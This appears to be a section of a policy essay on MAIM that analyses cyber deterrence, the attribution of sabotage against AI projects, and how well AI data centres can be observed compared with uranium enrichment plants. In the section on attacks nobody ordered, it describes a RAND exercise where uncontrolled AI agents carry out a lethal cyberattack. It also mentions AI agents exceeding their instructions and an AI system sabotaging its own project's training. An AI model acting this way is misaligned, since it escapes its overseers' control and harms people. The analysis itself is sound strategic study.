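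Deterrence can prevent the most serious attacks even if it fails to prevent lesser ones. Lindsay has written that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else", and Nye quotes the line with approval. In *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published in The Strategist, Nye also says that persistent engagement supports deterrence by raising an attacker's costs. His *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* (2022) adds that the alternatives to deterrence have done no better. So the United States and China might steal from and harass each other's AI companies for years and still hesitate to take a step that risked war.

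But constant friction would make MAIM's escalation ladder harder to use, because the target might not recognise a mild step as a warning. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, whom Nye also quotes, point out that a cyberattack that causes a small power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. A laboratory that deals with intrusions every week might fix the latest one and carry on, without anyone in government realising that a rival had tried to send a message. The rival could explain itself through diplomats, but it would have to admit what it had done.

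### Why has nobody taken down the American grid?

Hendrycks and Khoja use the American power grid to argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, but no cyberattack has taken down the grid, and no rival seems to want to test the threshold.

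This is a fair reply to critics who insist that every red line must be precise. But in this example only the threshold is vague, and everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay interpret American declarations about cyberattacks similarly, with Washington leaving its response open and relying on forces it can show to make the threat credible. The grid example therefore offers little support for a threat to use a secret weapon. The comparison is also weak because China loses almost nothing by leaving the American grid alone in peacetime, but might lose a great deal by giving up superintelligence.

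Hackers linked to Russia attacked Ukraine's grid in two successive years. Unlike the United States, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not threaten Russia with comparable retaliation, so the attacks are what Hendrycks and Khoja would predict. However, Russia was already fighting Ukraine, which gave it a motive to attack that it has lacked towards the United States. The attacks also had little effect. The 2015 blackout affected less than 1% of Ukraine's population and about 0.015% of its daily electricity consumption. When Russia began trying to cripple the power system in October 2022, it relied mainly on missiles and drones.

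The American grid may have escaped a large attack because one is difficult to carry out, because a rival would damage its own economy, or because nobody has had a good enough reason. Rivals may also be saving the option for a war. Nye cites reports that Russia and China had placed malicious software in the American grid, and wonders whether they meant it to be found, as a reminder of what they could do. If so, they were trying to deter the United States.

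With so many possible explanations, the absence of a major cyberattack on the grid is weak evidence for any one of them. To use invented figures, suppose the grid has a 95% chance of getting through a decade without a major cyberattack if deterrence is working, and a 90% chance if only the other obstacles protect it. A decade without such an attack then raises the odds that deterrence is working by a factor of only about 1.06. The evidence would be strong only if rivals had badly wanted to attack, had expected to succeed, and had still held back.

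### What AI changed in 2026

Most of this research predates AI systems that can find and exploit software weaknesses by themselves. Anthropic wrote that its Claude Mythos Preview model could do this across a very wide range of software. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint statement of AI-enabled attacks within months, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They also urged organisations to use AI to strengthen their defences.

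In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter with a similar message. They feared that AI would make sophisticated attacks cheaper and available to more people (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). They were also hopeful about defence, and described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help to fix weaknesses that had built up for years (quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)). Days later OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Some signatories sell the models they were warning about, but the intelligence agencies, which don't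 sell them, had reached much the same view.

Discovering more weaknesses would make it easier for a saboteur to decide whether to conceal or reveal its methods, because a state that can quickly replace a lost method can risk revealing one. But the target would be searching too. If defenders have a 10% chance of finding and repairing a given weakness each month, the weakness has about a 28% chance of lasting a year. If AI doubles the monthly chance to 20%, the chance of lasting a year falls to about 7%. A government whose secret methods stop working this quickly has less to threaten with and more reason to use them while they still work.

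The leader in an AI race may also have the best tools for defending its own project, and its advantage would grow as it approached the red line. If so, cyber threats would be weakest when MAIM depended on them most. Better AI will not remove every vulnerability, though. A senior Cyber Command official told Nye that almost every serious intrusion into American military networks had involved human error.

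## Does deterrence fail if sabotage cannot be attributed?

When a large AI project suffers a serious failure, its government needs to know whether the project was attacked, who attacked it, and whether it can prove this to others. Investigators have been wrong about the first two before. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that while Stuxnet was damaging centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate such an attack. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US military networks. The Pentagon at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the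 attacks seemed to originate.

Even a correct attribution may not persuade outsiders. When the United States accused North Korea of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, independent experts were sceptical until the FBI released more evidence. Governments often hold back their best evidence to protect their sources. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* describes going public as a trade-off that also depends on allies and the wider political situation. A government can repair its project and tighten security on a private suspicion, but if it wants allies to help punish a nuclear power, it needs evidence it can show them.

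### Degrees of certainty

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat attribution as a judgement that can be more or less certain, rather than a case that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They divide the work into three levels. Technical analysts ask how the intruders got in. Operational analysts piece together the whole attack and a profile of the attacker. Strategic officials ask who was responsible, why, and what response would be appropriate. Forensic evidence can often settle a narrow technical question, but uncertainty tends to grow as the questions become more political, so a government has to base its decision about whether to retaliate on the least certain answers.

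Knowing the culprit may not be enough either. According to *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’*, cyber operations have several stages and often several purposes, so it can be hard to judge how culpable an attacker is. A spy copying an AI model might crash the system by mistake, and the victim could identify the spy correctly but still misjudge the spy's intent.

Jon Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that large attacks are easier to attribute than small ones because they take more preparation, which leaves more evidence, and give the victim more reason to investigate. Rid and Buchanan find that the damage an attack does largely determines how much effort goes into investigating it, and that a company may ignore a breach that did no obvious harm. Blagden adds in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* (2020) that few states are capable of the most severe attacks, so there are fewer suspects.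 Lin points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) that the attacker cannot be sure it will stay hidden.

Lindsay's argument is reassuring about the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, because nobody would mistake a missile strike on a data centre for an accident, and few states could carry one out. It is less reassuring about covert sabotage lower down, where a mild attack is supposed to serve as a warning. Stuxnet is also an awkward case for the argument. It was large and expensive, yet it ran for more than a year before outside researchers, not the Iranians, uncovered it. Once people knew about the attack, they soon had a short list of suspects. The size of an operation seems to help more with finding the culprit than with noticing the attack.

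### A failed training run

Suppose that a national AI project loses months of work when a training run fails. Before any inquiry, its government thinks there is a 90% chance that the failure was an accident, a 7% chance that its main rival caused it, and a 3% chance that a third state did. Investigators then find evidence that is six times as likely to appear after sabotage as after an accident. Multiplying the two sabotage figures by six gives 42 and 18, which together with the 90 for an accident make 150. Dividing each figure by 150 gives a 60% chance of an accident, 28% for the rival and 12% for the third state. The evidence has quadrupled the probability that the rival was responsible, but there is still a 72% chance that retaliating against it would be a mistake.

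The table extends this invented example. In the last two rows, investigators also find traces that are ten times more likely to appear if the rival was responsible than if the failure was an accident.

| What investigators have found | Accident | Main rival | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Evidence six times likelier under sabotage | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Proof of sabotage, but no sign of who did it | 0% | 70% | 30% |
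| The six-to-one evidence and traces that only the rival tends to leave | 17% | 80% | 3% |
| The same, but the third state could have faked the traces just as easily | 13% | 61% | 26% |

How sure the government needs to be depends on what it would gain from retaliating and what a mistake would cost. Baliga and colleagues set the cost of hitting an innocent state at 1 and call the benefit of retaliating y. Retaliation is then worthwhile only if the chance of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the government must be more than 75% sure, and in the table only traces that nobody else could have faked make it that sure. If it is only 28% sure, it should retaliate only if y is above 0.72, so the benefit would have to offset most of the cost of hitting an innocent state.

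### Hiding behind another suspect

Baliga and colleagues use this rule in a model with one defender and several possible attackers. An attacker gains from attacking but loses if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees only an imperfect signal, so it may miss an attack, detect one that didn't happen, or blame the wrong state. Everyone knows how good the defender's information is, and each attacker considers how much an attack would increase its risk of retaliation.

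The main result is that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. In the example of the training run, suppose the main rival starts sabotaging projects twice as often. Given the same six-to-one evidence, the chance that the third state was responsible falls from 12% to about 9%. The third state is now less likely to face retaliation, so it attacks more often, which makes the main rival a little less suspect. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

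Attackers sometimes try to get another state blamed. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics and made the attack look North Korean. North Korea was a plausible culprit because of the Sony attack and other attacks. The model predicts this choice, since a state hiding its role does best to imitate one already under suspicion.

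In the paper's model, better detection can encourage attacks. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but when an attack looks Israeli, there is a 76% chance that it is. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. This makes evidence against Saudi Arabia too unreliable to act on, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which lowers the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 67%, below Iran's threshold. Iran therefore never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can.

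A very reliable clue to the attacker's identity can also weaken deterrence. If the United States discovers that some North Korean attacks contain a distinctive piece of code, it may become more hesitant to retaliate against North Korea for an attack that lacks the code. In the paper's numerical example, North Korea then attacks a third of the time, up from a quarter.

Reducing false alarms, however, always strengthens deterrence in the model. An AI project could do this by understanding its own accidents better. If accidents in the training example were half as common, the same evidence would imply a 40% chance that the rival was guilty, instead of 28%. A defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, though not to a harsher response after every incident. It may do best to promise a milder response when the evidence is especially ambiguous. *Cyber Deterrence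 with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) similarly finds that a defender who cannot reliably identify attackers can sometimes still deter them by signalling that it can retaliate.

The model assumes that retaliation is worthwhile once the defender is sure enough who attacked. That may be false between nuclear powers, because the attacker could hit back. In that case, better attribution would help identify the attacker but would not make the defender willing to retaliate.

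### Who is being threatened?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence worked partly because attacks could be clearly attributed, and that MAIM lacks this feature. A country under nuclear attack would know whom to retaliate against, but one whose AI project had broken down might not. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". A government that expects to lose its project to sabotage has a reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur is.

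Karl Mueller, one of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM soon after it appeared, sees attribution as a serious difficulty in deterring attacks on AGI projects. According to the editors' summary of his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), covert cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could undermine deterrence by punishment, because it is hard to credibly threaten an attacker who can deny responsibility.

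Hendrycks and Khoja's view is compatible with Mueller's because they are discussing threats against different states. Suppose that the United States is racing and China is considering sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja mean China's threat to stop the American project, which could deter the United States even if it did not know who would carry out the sabotage. Mueller means an American threat to punish China for sabotage, which is empty if China expects to remain hidden. Nye's analysis in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* supports this distinction. He argues that attribution problems do not greatly hinder denial, entanglement or norms, so they mainly weaken punishment.

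The earlier arithmetic of racing also supports Hendrycks and Khoja, because it includes the chance that sabotage succeeds but not the identity of the saboteur. If three states each had an independent 40% chance of stopping the project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78%. In the original example, that would deter a racing state that also expects a punishment of 50, but not one that expects to lose only its project. The true figure would probably be lower, because a defence that stopped one saboteur might also stop the others.

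Anonymity also makes sabotage more tempting, which makes the threat of it more believable. In an earlier example, a rival could reduce its expected loss by 12 by attacking. If it were certain to be caught and lose 40 to retaliation, it would hold back. With only a 25% chance of being caught and punished, its expected loss from retaliation would be 10, less than the 12 it would gain, so it would attack. Anonymity therefore weakens the threat of retaliation against saboteurs, as Mueller points out, but strengthens the threat of sabotage against the racing state.

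Anonymity could still weaken deterrence under MAIM, because a saboteur who expects to escape punishment has less reason to spare a harmless project, choose the mildest effective step, or wait for good evidence. Cautious projects might then be little safer from sabotage than reckless ones. If saboteurs would stop a racing project 60% of the time and a cautious one 50% of the time, racing raises the risk of being stopped by only ten percentage points. A known rival could promise to leave cautious projects alone, and others could hold it to that promise, but they could not do so with a rival they can't identify.

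### Can anonymous sabotage send a message?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that if diplomacy fails, early escalations will "act as a message that a line has been crossed". This only works if the target recognises the sabotage and can tell which line it crossed.

Blagden gives some reason to think that a target could work out what the saboteur wanted. He argues that states can hide their identity when they coerce others, but not their interests, because they have to reveal what they want the target to change. Iran could work out without advanced forensics that Stuxnet's makers wanted to hold back its nuclear programme, and that they were probably Israel, the United States or one of their allies. Blagden thinks that a victim can deter such attacks by threatening something all the suspects value, and that Iran tried this after Stuxnet, for example through cyberattacks on American finance and the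 Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012. He acknowledges that this may punish innocent states and create new enemies.

His argument fits a uranium plant better than an AI project. Natanz only enriched uranium, and only a few capable states badly wanted it to stop. An AI company may be serving customers, training a new commercial model, working for the military and experimenting with automated AI research at once. A saboteur could be objecting to any of these, or just trying to catch up with a competitor. There would also be many suspects, since even the leading state's allies might fear that it would lose control of its superintelligence.

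Blagden suggests that an innocent state can clear itself by giving up whatever it stood to gain from the attack. In an AI race, every competitor gains time when the leader is set back, so an innocent rival would have to pause its own programme for as long as the leader's was out of action. Such a pause would be very convincing, but a rival would be very unlikely to make it.

A saboteur could make its meaning clearer by linking the attack to a red line it had already announced. If a project failed three times, each time shortly after it resumed automated AI research, and its other work went on undisturbed, its managers would probably infer that the research had provoked the sabotage. But investigators would also have reason to suspect the state that announced the line. The saboteur would be safer if several states had announced the same line, because investigators would then have several suspects.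 A shared red line might therefore make anonymous sabotage easier to understand and, for the reason Baliga and colleagues give, more common.

### An attack that nobody ordered

Wildeford and Delaney also suggest that the attacker might be an AI system with no clear operator. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that RAND ran in 2025 to explore this possibility. Four groups, totaling 50 people, went through the same two-hour scenario. About a third of the participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. All of them played senior American officials advising the president.

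At the start of the exercise, a huge cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. All four groups of players debated whether China was responsible. If it was, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They realised that they could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

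A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. A group that had mobilised against China in the first week would have antagonised the country whose help it now needed. Players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted better ways to tell an accidental attack from a deliberate one, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI.

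RAND designed the scenario to explore a loss of control, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely one is. It does show how much the players' response depended on a fact they did not have. Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their instructions have since made an AI acting on its own a more plausible suspect.

Under MAIM, the suspect might be the AI system that the project is building. Suppose that 5 of the 90 percentage points assigned to an accident in the training example belong instead to an AI system acting without orders, and that its interference looks just like sabotage. After the six-to-one evidence, the probability that the system is responsible is 17%, compared with 10% for the third state, and the main rival's probability falls from 28% to 24%. The system would become a more likely suspect as it became more capable, which is also when rivals would have the most reason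 to attack. A threat of retaliation that restrains governments might have no effect on such a system, and a government could try to escape blame by making its own sabotage look like the AI's work.

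## Are AI data centres as easy to read as enrichment plants?

A government that threatens to sabotage dangerous AI projects must be able to recognise them. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in AI Frontiers that the difficulty of doing so is MAIM's most serious problem. He thinks chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, which may come in bursts too fast for observers to follow. He also thinks that too many laboratories share the work and that spying on them could itself provoke a conflict.

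He worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack a harmless project. He also worries that it might miss a powerful new model design and respond too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme a closer parallel to MAIM than the Cold War, so uranium enrichment is a good comparison. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to a few per cent for reactor fuel, or to about 90% for a bomb. Governments have decades of experience watching enrichment plants, and inspectors can enter many of them.

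### Finding the site

A secret enrichment plant can be very small. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes an estimate by the proliferation specialist Marvin Miller that a centrifuge plant making 25 kilograms of 90%-enriched uranium a year would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts and cover about 500 square metres. Such a plant would also normally release very little material to detect.

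Before 1991 the IAEA mainly checked the sites and material that governments declared. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995), a study for the US Congress, describes how Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme, partly near sites that inspectors were visiting. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) reports that after the Gulf War UN inspectors found an enrichment factory that had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

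Iraq's factory separated uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and few analysts were looking for. Even after losing the Gulf War, Iraq left its electromagnetic plants out of its April 1991 declaration, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The IAEA then began reforms that led in 1997 to a model agreement giving inspectors more information and wider access, though only in countries that accept it.

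An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Iran had not yet declared it, but an opinion article in Common Dreams (2012) points out that Iran's safeguards agreement at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. The IAEA now asks governments to report a plant as soon as they decide to build it.

Iran built its next plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. On 25 September 2009, the American, French and British leaders announced that they had given the IAEA detailed evidence of the plant the previous day (The White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). Inspectors visited a month later and found it at an advanced stage of construction (Iran Watch, *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, 2009).

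Satellites had photographed tunnel entrances at Fordow since 2004. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* suggests that the early tunnels may have been unrelated to enrichment, and that work on the plant began between June 2006 and June 2007. An analyst could therefore have known exactly where the site was without realising that it mattered.

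The agency's inspectors found none of these plants on their own, but the Iraqi case is the most worrying for MAIM. The New York Times reported in 2009 that Washington had been tracking Fordow for years, so the United States could have prepared to sabotage the plant before it opened. But it could not deter Iran from building the plant while Iran believed that nobody knew about it.

A large AI data centre is much harder to hide. The research organisation Epoch AI uses public sources to track the biggest ones. Its *Data centers* listed 99 sites in late November 2026, with computing equipment that could draw 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, over 12,000 times the power Miller's centrifuge plant would need.

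Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that most searches begin with a company announcement, a news story or a planning document. Researchers then check satellite images for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in a Mississippi county, the researchers recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

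Without such a lead, data centres are much harder to find. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to discovering them, because the buildings can look too generic. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share lay between 30% and 79%. Many of the missing sites may be data centres of less than 100 megawatts, which attract less attention but could together hold a lot of compute.

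Coverage of China is especially thin. In September, only three of the 86 sites on Epoch AI's list were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the data, attributes this to the limits of public sources and warns against treating it as a measure of how much China has built. American companies announce their projects and file public permits, which Chinese intelligence officers can read. American agencies have spy satellites and intercepted communications, so they surely know more about Chinese sites than Epoch AI does, but they have to work harder than their Chinese counterparts to get this information.

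A capable intelligence service should be able to find nearly all the largest AI sites, but it could easily miss a small centrifuge plant. This difference shrinks if a country can do dangerous AI work at many smaller sites.

### Measuring its size

Inspectors at an enrichment plant measure the nuclear material and compare their results with the operator's records. They also take samples for analysis and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They interpret their measurements in terms of the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

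The measure makes a stockpile easy to assess. The 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to up to 60% by June 2025 contained at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. Dividing that by 25 gives 10.6 significant quantities, the source of the common estimate of about ten bombs. But the method depends on access, which Iran has refused since the 2025 strikes.

Epoch AI can estimate a data centre's computing capacity from satellite images, without entering the site. Its researchers count the cooling units and estimate how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so this gives the power of the computing equipment. They divide that power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment, to get the number of chips, and multiply by each chip's speed. They express the result as the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a widely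 used model, that would have the same computing capacity.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The six estimates it had for one American site ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. Errors can be larger when its researchers misidentify equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was implausible for a building of that size, and later realised they had confused two types of cooling. Their model cannot yet handle Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious cooling fans outside.

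Estimating chips from power adds more uncertainty, because outsiders can seldom see which chips a company has installed. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from the company's known purchases. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, since they reveal little about the type or number of chips or the power consumed. FAS accepts that the images cannot show chips, but considers them useful for roughly estimating capacity and for checking construction.

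How much computing a data centre can do with a given amount of power depends heavily on its chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and the capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The figure is about 0.84 kilowatts at Colossus 2, an American site with the capacity of 1.475 million H100s. An observer who measured Horinger's power perfectly but assumed it had the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

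Estimates also go out of date quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, but by the end of the month Epoch AI's figures implied about 5.5%. The largest computing capacity at any one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Observers are better at following construction. In April 2025 the company building a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. According to FAS, the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Photographs can also reveal what a company has not disclosed. In April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the original Colossus site, though FAS reports that xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

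Enrichment is therefore easier to measure than AI when inspectors have access, and harder when they don't. Foreigners can estimate the capacity of a Chinese data centre to within a factor of two or three using satellites, while Iran can keep the world from learning how much highly enriched uranium it has. But when nuclear inspectors do have access, they can measure the dangerous material itself, whereas computing capacity is only one ingredient of an AI system.

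### Knowing what goes on inside

A centrifuge plant only enriches uranium, so inspectors mainly want to know how far it is enriching the uranium and whether any has gone missing. Tiny particles of uranium settle on surfaces in the plant, and laboratories can measure how enriched they are. The IAEA introduced this sampling as a standard tool after 1995, and Cochran quotes Miller's judgement that it had become a significant deterrent to secretly making highly enriched uranium in a declared plant. In 2005 inspectors still could not verify a plant's full capacity or tell whether its operator had made more low-enriched uranium than declared.

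Outsiders have no equivalent of those particles for a data centre. They can look for signs that a site is running and how busy it is, but those signs don't show what the computers are working on. Epoch AI concluded that buildings at Horinger were operating because it could see the blur of moving fans, water vapour above cooling towers and cars parked outside. It also used a local government notice about the completion of one building. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can photograph heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which may make it easier to tell how busy a site is.

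A company can use the same data centre to run experiments, train a model, or run the finished model for customers. Recognising large training runs would not be enough to detect automated AI research, because that research would also involve running huge numbers of copies of a trained model. From outside, a data centre where AI systems were designing their successors could look like one where they were answering customers' questions.

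A data centre's owner may not control the work inside it either. By the end of 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Some of them rent much of their compute to AI developers, and which developer uses which site is often secret. Developers can also rent abroad. Chinese companies have used American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, so a complete survey of buildings in China would still miss part of China's AI development.

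A developer can also divide its work between sites, as Google did in 2023 when it trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and thinks intelligence services may not be able to keep track of them all. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that AI-assisted inspection could help if development became less centralised in the far future. Arnold objects that the tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

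The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more general explanation in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so a government can hide military work behind commercial work. AI is also so deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces that a thorough inspection would expose secrets far beyond the activity being inspected.

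Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it has a narrow range of uses. An inspector who enters a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks, aircraft or war plans. To verify the use of an advanced AI model, inspectors would probably need to know about its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Vaynman and Volpe think governments would find this exposure more dangerous than going without an agreement.

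Vaynman and Volpe think governments can affect how easy it is to tell military technology from civilian technology. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could likewise require military AI to run on separate hardware or carry technical markers, though they expect AI to blur the line between military and civilian uses if governments do nothing.

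Their argument is about weapons agreements, but a state that practises MAIM wants to know whether a project is heading for superintelligence. Separating military from civilian AI would not tell it that. A private company could alarm foreign governments by automating its own research for commercial reasons, even if it never worked for the armed forces, while a military system that identifies ships in photographs might not threaten the strategic balance.

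Vaynman and Volpe are also more optimistic than Arnold about how visible breakthroughs towards AGI will be. They assume these will be fairly transparent, because private companies lead the field and have strong commercial reasons to publicise their successes. This assumption has been reasonable so far, but companies do not publicise everything immediately. For example, the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 came from work with unreleased models.

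The risk of attacking the wrong project rises with the number of sites. Suppose a country has 20 large AI sites, one of which houses a project to build superintelligence. A foreign intelligence service has a method that flags the dangerous site 90% of the time and each harmless site 10% of the time. On average, it will flag 0.9 dangerous sites and 1.9 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the flagged sites will therefore be harmless, even though the method classifies each site correctly 90% of the time.

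An enrichment plant is much easier to understand than an AI data centre, provided that inspectors can get in. From outside, the purpose of either can be hard to tell, as it was with the tunnels at Fordow. But once a government knows that a building contains centrifuges, it knows most of what it needs to know about the building's purpose, whereas knowing that it contains AI chips reveals very little about what they are for.

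### Judging how close the project is

The IAEA's timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect that someone has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material. The goals are based on the agency's estimates of conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency cautiously assumes that the country has already built the necessary facilities and tested all the other components. The table combines the conversion times in the IAEA's current glossary with the standard goals that Cochran lists.

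| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals are not always strict enough. Cochran finds the conversion time for metal realistic, because he calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. At that speed, a country could finish its bomb parts before inspectors who met the one-month goal noticed anything missing. He adds that even a month would be too short for diplomacy to stop the country, and that the agency inspects less often than its goals imply. The agency may accept slower detection in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared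 nuclear work.

Experts also dispute the significant quantity. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower. By that measure, Iran's 2025 stockpile would have been enough for more than 80 bombs. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the official figure is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe it that way. He notes that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, which the underfunded agency could hardly afford.

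Still, a disputed measure for uranium is much better than none, and no one can say how many chips would suffice for superintelligence. The physics of a bomb does not change, and the agency has kept the same quantities for uranium since 1980. The number of chips needed would fall as researchers found better methods, which they might keep secret. If a government chose a number of chips as its warning sign, ordinary commercial projects might pass it within a year or two.

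Arnold therefore wants observers to track new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, as well as talent and energy, rather than concentrate on compute, chips and data centres. His main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 solved difficult mathematical and programming problems about as well as o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, even though American export controls denied Chinese companies the best chips.

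DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months, at a cost of roughly $5.6 million in chip rental. A cluster of that size needs about 3 megawatts, less than a fiftieth of Horinger's electrical power for computing, and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. American technology shares fell sharply after R1's release. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the achievement had surprised them, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication that Arnold quotes.

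This shows that an observer who judges a rival by its chips can underestimate it. But the case is weaker evidence of a hidden leap than it seems. DeepSeek's figure left out its earlier research and experiments, and SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Anyone surprised in January had also missed public information, since DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and published V3 in December.

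R1 also did not put China ahead. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier, and a company that knows something is possible can often reproduce it at lower cost. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence of how quickly a follower can catch up than of whether a leader could pull ahead without being noticed.

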